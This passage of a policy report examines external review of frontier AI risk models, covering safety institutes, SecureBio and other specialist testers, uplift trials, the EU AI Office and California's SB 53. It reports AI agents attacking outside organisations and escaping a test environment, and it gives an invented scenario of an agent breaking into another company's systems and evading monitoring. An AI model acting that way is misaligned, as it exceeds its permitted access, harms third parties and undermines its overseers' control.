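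The American concern is reasonable for a model that is very good at hacking, since every additional tester is another place from which someone could steal or misuse it. But if the institutes test in sequence and AISI receives a model only after its release, the developer cannot use AISI's findings to decide whether or how to release it. And if the American results are classified, a second institute with early access may be the only one able to publish a warning in time.

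### What the institutes cannot do

All this testing is voluntary for developers. In June 2026 the White House was still urging Meta to join the American review programme, which OpenAI, Google and others had already joined (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). A company that expects a bad result can decline to join, just as it could leave METR's pilot.

Neither institute can block a release, though bills before the US Congress would give a federal regulator that power. The US government has other means of restricting releases. According to Bloomberg, the government stopped Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. But political officials make such decisions, and they may have their own reasons and need not explain which test result, if any, persuaded them.

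CAISI has also moved closer to those officials. Its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, follows Trump's September 29 order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", described in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to the president's science adviser and to the national cyber director, whose office had made the request about British testing. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

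Closer ties could give the testers better intelligence about attackers and get their serious findings heard sooner. They could also make it harder to publish a finding that embarrasses the administration or a company it favours. If an institute withholds its threat model and most of its results, outsiders have little way to tell whether this has happened.

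## Biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists hired as reviewers

AI developers also hire specialists from private organisations that study dangerous pathogens or computer break-ins. These specialists mostly write or run tests, or question a model themselves to see how much help it gives. Developers seldom ask them, at least on the record, whether the threat model behind the tests is right.

### Who does which job

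Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *SecureBio AI* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The best known of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. The table below, which also lists other specialists, combines credits from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025); *SecureBio*, part of an online digest of Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card; and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection.

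| Specialist | Developer | Work |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others | Built virology tests and a test of evading DNA-order screening; assessed OpenAI models before release |
| Deloitte | Anthropic | Wrote questions on biological weapons; helped build long virology tasks |
| Signature Science | Anthropic | Helped build the long virology tasks |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Helped build short tasks in computational biology |
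| Gryphon Scientific | OpenAI | Helped build questions on biological risk and hands-on laboratory skill |
| Irregular | Reflection | Ran its private hacking tests on the Beam model |
| Handshake and Mercor | Reflection | Red-teamed Beam for 1,500 hours between them |

Reflection's 1,500 hours covered everything from biological weapons to copyright, so the total says little about how hard anyone looked at a particular danger.

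The American research institute RAND has tested AI agents on biology tasks. Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks, according to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026), so RAND learned little about what those models could do.

Few of these commissions examine the threat model itself. The best-documented exception is the review of gpt-oss, in which SecureBio and two other reviewers got OpenAI to spell out its assumptions about the attacker. SecureBio has also written a report on one of Anthropic's risk reports. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that external checking is still uneven. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The chapter on automated research has a section on external testing by METR, but the chapter on chemical and biological weapons has none, although outside experts may have helped with the red-teaming.

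### A test before release

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a particularly thorough review commissioned by OpenAI. OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous biology questions and also supplied a version of the model without trained refusals. The model outscored every human specialist on each of SecureBio's four written tests. SecureBio then set longer tasks, such as rebuilding published biological AI tools from the scientific papers that describe them. On average, the model recovered 82% of the original tools' performance.

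SecureBio's virologists and molecular biologists questioned the version of the model without refusals. They found that it gave experts meaningful help with research that could be used for good or harm, but its judgment was so poor that a person still had to guide it. This finding is relevant to OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which concerns helping experts create new threats. In its summary, SecureBio doesn't say how close the model came to that threshold.

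SecureBio tested the safeguards separately, after OpenAI had released the model to a small group of trusted organisations. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it was treating the model as "High" in biology and hacking and that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risks. SecureBio's result gives some reason to doubt that the safeguards were sufficient, unless OpenAI tightened the filters before the wider launch.

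SecureBio works under terms that protect its independence fairly well. Under its published principles, it keeps control of its methods and conclusions, and a developer may ask it to remove confidential information but not unfavourable results. It also withholds some test tasks from everyone so that it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on the others. Its reviews are limited more by time than by these terms. For GPT-5.5, it had access to the pre-release versions for eight days in April 2026.

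### Asking experts for numbers

Structured expert judgment comes closest to testing the threat model itself, because the experts give a numerical estimate for each step towards the harm. Researchers at RAND developed the best-known version, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. Murray and colleagues used a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) for their nine models of cyberattacks.

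Each expert studies the same evidence and, for every factor in the model, privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Asking for the extremes first makes experts less likely to give too narrow a range. After a discussion and a second round of estimates, the organisers combine the answers. They should keep the spread as well as the average, because if one expert puts a chance at 2% and another at 40%, the average of 21% describes neither view.

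The method is slow. For one of the ransomware models, each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a written reason, and then complete a second round. This took weeks or months, and a developer may have released another model by then. Murray and colleagues also recruited their nine experts by convenience. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that very few people understand both AI development and the danger in question.

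*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests language models as members of an expert panel. The models are cheap, and an auditor can rerun the exercise. It is much harder to establish that their estimates are right, because nobody will observe the true yearly number of AI-assisted attacks under assumptions that may never hold. A panel of humans or models may also accept the organisers' list of factors as given, and careful estimates of those factors will not reveal a pathway that the list omits.

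### Trials with a control group

An uplift trial measures how much a model improves what people can do. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in the threat model and randomly assign them to a group with the model or a control group with only the internet. Both groups attempt the same harmless stand-in task. Graders then compare the results, ideally without knowing who had the model.

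Keeping the control group away from AI is becoming harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes that search engines now include AI in their results and that participants can consult a chatbot at home. Either would make the two groups more alike, so the trial would understate the model's effect. Laboratory trials also need observers to keep people safe, and an observer who helps too much can spoil the comparison. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) adds that a truly representative group of participants is probably impossible, and that a threat model about teams may need to be tested with teams.

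*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers gave 153 novices a series of harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. That is about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. In exploratory analyses, the people with models were more willing to start tasks and got further through the procedures.

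*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a very different result for work done on a computer. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks, usually one each. Across eight sets of problems, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. One unusually diligent participant can shift the average in a group of ten, but the gap is large.

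Anthropic's own trials fall between the two, because participants write a laboratory procedure but do not carry it out. *Section 2*, from the same digest of the Mythos Preview card, reports that in a virology trial the control group earned an average of 27% of the marks and the best AI arrangement earned 68%. Participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. A procedure with four critical errors would probably fail, so the trial shows that the written procedures improved greatly, but not that anyone could have used them.

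Anthropic considered this trial alongside expert red-teaming and automated tests. It does not wait for proof of uplift before adding safeguards. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it adopted stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. It did not relax this view after the disappointing laboratory trial, and in September 2026 it still judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

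### Simulated attacks on a network

Hacking specialists can test more directly, because an attack on a practice network uses much the same skills as a real one. An AI agent has to find a way in and move from machine to machine until it reaches a goal, such as a protected file, as on the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges. The testers record how far it gets and repeat the test, since the same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. A good simulation also includes alarms and decoys, because an attacker who gets noticed may get no further.

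*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open collection of such networks, repeated each test three times. In June 2026 the leading systems could find and exploit weaknesses, but their results varied between runs, and they failed to complete long chains of steps and set off decoys and alarms.

Irregular used its own private challenges to test Reflection's Beam model. Beam succeeded in 43% to 60% of attempts on single tasks, depending on the type of task, but completed none of the full attack scenarios. Irregular concluded that the tested version could give skilled attackers limited help with narrow tasks and did not materially change the threat. Reflection cited this to support its own "Limited" rating for hacking risk.

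Irregular, the specialist reviewer, gave an opinion on the danger as well as a score, which is unusual. But it tested Beam working alone and did not compare hackers with and without the model, so its view on how much Beam helps a skilled attacker is an expert judgment rather than a measured uplift. Reflection's summary also leaves out how many challenges Irregular set and how much computing time it allowed.

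OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when the software around it condensed earlier work to keep the important parts available. A tester without that software could underestimate the model. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, since an attacker may be willing to pay for twenty attempts if one works.

### Whether a good score means a dangerous model

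Mueller and Donoughe, whose organisation builds many of the biology tests, call it "an open question" how scores translate into real-world risk. This matters because developers use so many written tests. The research group Epoch AI counted the biological evaluations in the main developers' system cards and found that about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were automatically graded questions.

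The first reason for doubt is tacit skill, the know-how people acquire through practice and struggle to write down. Someone with perfect instructions may still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that cells look unhealthy. In the large laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests they needed to see the work done. The researchers also point out that experts write the usual test questions in technical language. A model may answer such a question perfectly and still be of little use to a novice who wouldn't know to ask it.

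An attacker also needs materials. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals usually got past one commercial system for screening DNA orders, but SecureBio judged the method inconvenient in practice. If most novices fail at the lab work because they lack tacit skill, or cannot get supplies, better answers from a model raise an attacker's chance of success only a little. An earlier review co-written by Hooker, of the AI company Cohere, concluded that the models of its time posed no immediate biological risk and that much of the research was speculative, but today's models are far more capable than the ones it covered.

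In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit skill as a barrier because they assume instructions cannot make up for a lack of experience. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to document how to produce viruses. If words can convey most of the skill, a model that explains each step and diagnoses mistakes could replace much of the training. The ultranationalist's case is a serious warning, but making an explosive is different from growing a virus, and one man's success doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

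SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that AI can raise the total danger of biological attacks by letting many more people make a serious attempt, even if each person's chance of success stays low. Troubleshooting experiments, redesigning proteins and evading DNA screening each used to take years of training, which kept the pool of possible attackers small. AI models now offer parts of that expertise cheaply and on demand.

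The laboratory trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn untrained people into competent virologists in a few weeks. But only about nine people finished, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the result can't settle the argument about today's models. The trial also provides little evidence about people who have some laboratory training and lack only specialist knowledge. They may gain the most from a model that excels at written problems, so a threat model should treat them separately from novices.

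### Anthropic's new threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's policy has one threshold concerning people with basic training who want to make a known weapon and another concerning novel weapons. On May 26, 2026, Anthropic narrowed the threshold for novel weapons to models that can replace scarce experts.

In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Mythos 5 would probably have crossed the old threshold, which covered AI that could "significantly help" such attackers. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the new threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

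The change is defensible because "significantly help" could describe a good search engine, whereas the new wording names an obstacle that experts can discuss and test. But Anthropic raised the threshold within weeks of releasing a model that would probably have failed to clear it safely, which is when outside review of the threshold would have been most useful. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts scarce expertise as the main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. A model might instead reduce the need for expertise, for example by finding an approach that ordinary scientists could follow.

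Neither Anthropic nor the specialists it works with appear to have published anything showing that outside experts proposed the change or checked it before it took effect. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web noted in August that the trust had not done so.

### What developers tell their readers

Specialists who were not hired can still check a developer's work if the developer publishes enough detail. STREAM is a reporting standard designed for this purpose, with 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological risk. The criteria include explaining which threat model a test relates to, how the developer graded the answers, how well human experts did, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

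Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most tests independently, all three authors settled the disagreements, and the companies could object. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, but none met the other seven. No report gave a sample question, a full account of how testers got the best performance from the model, or a concrete finding that would have disproved its conclusion.

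The best-reported test in the o3 document at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. These companies were already among the most open, so a wider sample would probably have scored lower. McCaslin also helped write the standard. The reports came out before the standard existed, so the scores reflect how much readers could learn from them, not whether anyone broke a rule.

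The missing details could change a reader's view of the danger. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the humans had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an easy form of the Virology Capabilities Test. On the harder form that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier form did not show.

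Nobody seems to have repeated this count for the much longer system cards of 2026. The extra length may not have solved the problem, since Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* still found verifiability to be a challenge. The first version of STREAM scores only question-and-task tests, not uplift trials or expert red-teaming, both of which Anthropic now uses to judge biological risk. It does offer provisional advice on uplift trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials, and avoids "uplift study" as its main term because the phrase doesn't specify the design, the quantity measured or the direction of the effect.

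SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's. This gives readers some of the information a system card may leave out, such as which version of the model the specialists had and for how long.

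## The European AI Office's scrutiny of systemic-risk modelling

The European Commission's AI Office oversees providers, EU law's term for companies that supply general-purpose AI models, and can demand many of the details that system cards leave out. Providers of the most capable models have to assess how those models could cause large-scale harm, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them for doing this badly.

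### What the AI Act requires

The extra duties apply to models with systemic risk. The legal definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to highly capable models and could cause widespread harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model falls into this class either because of the computing power used to train it or because the Commission decides that it does.

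Article 55 of the AI Act requires these providers to test the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Of these duties, the duty to assess risks calls for a threat model, although the article contains neither the term nor instructions for building one. The assessment must cover risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it.

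These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028. The amendment did not postpone enforcement for general-purpose models.

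### From a scenario to a Model Report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. Signing is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers its Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

A signatory starts by identifying risks, which must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, taking into account any information from the AI Office or its scientific advisers. For each risk it writes scenarios, which correspond to the risk pathways in a threat model. The Code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail, so the signatory largely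 decides how many to write.

The provider then builds a risk model from the scenarios and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express these estimates in words, such as "moderate", or in numbers. The Code requires "state-of-the-art" methods, but Ziosi and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of such AI models. This makes the requirement hard to enforce, because a provider can defend almost any serious method as the state of the art.

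Next, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests are weak, the model later improves or safeguards fail. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable by these criteria. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company has signed the Code, so it presumably gives the Office tiers for this risk in another document.

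The provider brings all this together in a Safety and Security Model Report, where it must explain in detail why the risk is acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The report must also include the risk modelling results, the assumptions about how people will use the model, all relevant test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. Outside reviewers found such conditions and samples missing from developers' reports, but under the Code the Office should receive both without having to ask.

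The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. A provider acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report first and the rest up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, the provider must normally update the report at least every six months, and sooner if an incident or a change to the model undermines the report's reasoning. Unlike Chinese authorities, who approve some AI services before release, the Office does not approve models in advance, so people may be using a model while officials are still reading its report.

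### When a provider needs outside evaluators

Signatories must also have independent evaluators test their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions, which apply when the provider has shown that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or when it could not find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Providers must justify using either exception in the Model Report. The first makes sense for a minor variant of an existing model. The second could excuse many providers, because few organisations can do this work. The Office would therefore need to ask whom the provider approached and how early.

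The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. After release, the provider must also give suitable independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. This gives evaluators much better protection than METR had under Anthropic's veto in March 2026.

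However, these evaluators test the AI model, and the Code does not clearly require any of them to review the provider's risk model. It mentions outside auditors of the company's risk management only "as appropriate". The AI Office is therefore the main outside reader of the risk model.

### An invented Model Report

Suppose an invented company, Northlight, is about to release an agent that does software work for customers. One of its loss-of-control scenarios begins with a task that the agent cannot complete by permitted means. The agent finds a password belonging to another company, breaks into that company's systems and damages its data. Northlight estimates the risk as a product:

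expected intrusions per year = tasks × share with no permitted solution × chance of a break-in on such a task × share of break-ins that monitoring fails to stop

Northlight expects its agent to receive 100 million tasks a year, 1% of them with no permitted solution. The agent never broke into a system in 10,000 test runs on such tasks, so Northlight puts the chance of a break-in at 1 in 10,000 per task and calls this estimate cautious. That implies 100 attempted break-ins a year. Northlight's monitor failed to stop 5% of the break-ins that staff staged, so the company expects five intrusions a year. The agent is already capable of such break-ins, but Northlight's next risk tier begins at ten expected intrusions a year, so the company reports an acceptable risk with a twofold safety margin.

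The Office could begin with the statistics. When an event never occurs in *n* independent tests, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For Northlight's tests, that limit is 3 in 10,000, which would mean 15 intrusions a year and put the agent in the next tier. Northlight's figure may be right, but it ran too few tests to support it.

| Part of the report | Northlight's position | What the Office could do |
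|---|---|---|
| Scenario | One agent acts alone | Ask why no scenario has agents working together, as they did against Hugging Face |
| Chance of a break-in | 1 in 10,000 | Read more transcripts for signs that the agent recognised the test; run further tests |
| Monitoring | Fails to stop 5% | Ask who staged the break-ins; have experts try to evade the monitor |
| Yearly tasks | 100 million | Compare the forecast with actual use in the next update |
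| Acceptable level | Fewer than ten intrusions a year | Ask why Northlight chose ten |

The monitoring figure is probably the easiest to test. If outside experts got past the monitor in 20% of attempts, the estimate would rise from five to 20 intrusions a year, even if Northlight's figure for the chance of a break-in were accepted. The acceptable level is much harder to challenge because neither the Act nor the Code sets a limit on intrusions, so the Office would have to show that Northlight had not justified its choice. The Office has more influence over a missing scenario, because it can tell Northlight about the danger of cooperating agents, and the company must then take that information into account when it next identifies risks.

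### What the Office can demand

The AI Office exercises legal powers held by the Commission. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the Commission can request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million.

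The Commission can evaluate a model when the provider's documents are not enough to establish whether it has complied, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model and its source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that gives incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request can be fined for that alone, whereas METR had no comparable sanction to support its assurance checklist.

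A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the Office a "qualified alert", which may lead to an evaluation. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. Commission officials decide how to respond, but the alert gives outside scientists a formal way to report a danger that neither the provider nor the Office has noticed.

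The Office also has three new sources of information besides the companies' official reports: a complaint tool for the public, a channel for businesses that build on a provider's model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. The whistleblower tool may be the most useful for checking a Model Report, since an employee can recognise a false statement about monitoring or training even if it looks consistent in the report.

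### What the Office has done so far

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release.

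The question about recommendations could produce valuable evidence, because outsiders rarely learn whether a company acted on criticism unless the company or the critic says so publicly. The Office has not published the answers. Virkkunen did not name the companies, though she said that only some developers of the most advanced models had received the safety questions. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported that about 30 companies had received questions on safety, transparency and copyright, but Euractiv's figure of more than 30 covers only the copyright requests.

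dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed in October that it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents attacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the Office acted after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed in October closely match those of August, so these may be the same requests rather than a second round.

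A Commission spokesman also warned on September 11 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a fine, recall or completed model evaluation under these powers, or of an alert from the scientific panel. No published case shows a provider changing its risk model because of the Office's questions, though this may have happened in private, since the Office had been in close contact with some companies for months before it sent formal requests.

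The Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety, divided mainly by type of risk. This could give the Office specialists in subjects that a small staff cannot cover, such as biological weapons. But no contractor's review of a particular provider's risk model appears to be public.

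The Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets the rules and which models they cover. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

### Models that have not been released

The 2026 incidents exposed a disagreement about when the Act begins to apply. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that, according to the Commission, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. On this view, a provider has to consider what an unreleased model might do during a hacking test.

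Others read the Act more narrowly. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation centred on the moment of sale, and that there is no clear consensus on the Office's powers over models still in testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

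If the narrow reading is right, the Office may have little power over unreleased research prototypes such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of Article 55 better, because the article expressly includes risks from development. However, Article 55 applies only to models that meet the Act's definition, so its wording does not settle which reading is right, and a court may have to decide.

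The Code partly closes this gap for companies that have signed it. They agree to assess risks throughout development, run lighter tests at chosen points, and describe in the Model Report how they use a model to build or evaluate other models. But a model that never goes on the market may not need its own Model Report, so the Office would depend on incident reports and its own questions to learn about it.

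According to Soares, Brussels has admitted that OpenAI did not file a required report on a May 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Code gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

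### Signatories and other providers

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. In July 2025 xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Every provider of a model with systemic risk has the same duties under Article 55 and faces the same maximum fines, whether or not it has signed.

Signing the Code mainly affects how a provider demonstrates compliance. The Office can compare a signatory's documents with the Code's detailed list, although the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A non-signatory must show the Commission an adequate alternative way to comply. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which includes the 2026 amendments, also requires every provider to cooperate with the Commission as necessary.

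A provider that has not signed the Code might design a better risk model than the Code asks for, or a much less thorough one. It has not promised to send a Model Report by release day or not to retaliate against outside evaluators, so the Office may have to request information that signatories send automatically. How Meta demonstrates compliance is not public. A provider that refuses to sign can still have its own policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists published frameworks for Meta and four other American or British-based developers, but none for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

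### Objections from industry

Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Complying with the Code takes a lot of work, especially for a company that releases several models a year. But the experts who chaired the drafting expected the safety and security chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Smaller companies may write less detailed reports, and no company has to repeat an assessment that is still appropriate.

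Much of the work is also familiar to large developers. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the measures with what leading companies already say they do. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code and partly on California's law, which suggests a company could use much of the same document for both. The burden is therefore a better argument for shorter reports on minor releases than for removing the duty to model risks.

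Secrecy is a stronger concern, because a thief who obtained a set of unredacted Model Reports would learn a great deal about the most advanced models and the weaknesses in their safeguards. The Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, but this duty does not prevent theft by intruders. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, examine technical protections that would let outsiders evaluate a model in depth without exposing the provider's data. These would help with evaluations, but the Office must still store the written reports safely.

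Companies can also doubt whether 36 people are competent to judge risk models on subjects from virology to hacking, and without help those people probably are not. The Office can appoint experts, call on the scientific panel and read the reports of the provider's external evaluators, so its competence depends largely on how often it uses these sources. Benifei argues that the Office needs more political backing, money and technical expertise to act immediately.

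### Objections from civil society

Critics outside the industry can object that the provider still writes the risk model and chooses the acceptable level of risk. The four compulsory risks limit this freedom, but a provider could leave out an awkward scenario within any of them. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have fixed a problem or switched to another model. He thinks regulators should focus on preventing further incidents, for example by restricting a model's internet access until the provider deals with the safety problem.

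Providers know their models best, so it makes sense for them to write the first version of a threat model, but the Office has to be willing to test the assumptions itself. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU considers the AI Act strong enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of fines or bans. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calls the first information requests necessary but not enough to enforce the Act.

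The other problem is confidentiality. Signatories have to publish summaries of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The Office has the considerable advantage of seeing passages that Anthropic would redact from a public risk report. But the public has to trust that officials read those passages critically, because it has no equivalent of METR's published reviews to check. The Office could publish the questions it asked and say whether the provider changed its assessment, without revealing how to misuse a model.

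## American laws and pledges on outside review

No federal law lets American officials demand a developer's risk assessment and test it, as the European AI Office can. President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the voluntary pre-release review that Trump set up in June 2026. Binding rules have come from the states, beginning with California.

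### What California makes developers publish

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A developer with a more efficient training method could therefore build a dangerous model that the law does not cover. In the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may also pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require another law.

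SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The "single incident" requirement excludes some threat models, such as a thousand separate ransomware attacks that do $2 billion in damage in total but only $2 million each.

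California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set capability thresholds and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, this report must include the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, and the involvement of third-party evaluators, "if any". Developers can publish the same information in a system card instead.

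A developer can therefore comply by stating that no outsider took part. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis. Lawmakers dropped this requirement before the final vote. The audits would have checked whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, so a company could have passed by following a protocol based on a bad threat model.

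California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Violations include failing to follow one's own framework and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. These penalties give readers of a risk report some protection against lies but little against honest mistakes, such as the filter gap that Anthropic failed to notice for eleven months.

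A developer may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that changes a capability threshold, as Anthropic did for novel weapons in May 2026, would have to explain the change if it is material, but would not need anyone outside the company to accept the explanation.

### What state officials receive in confidence

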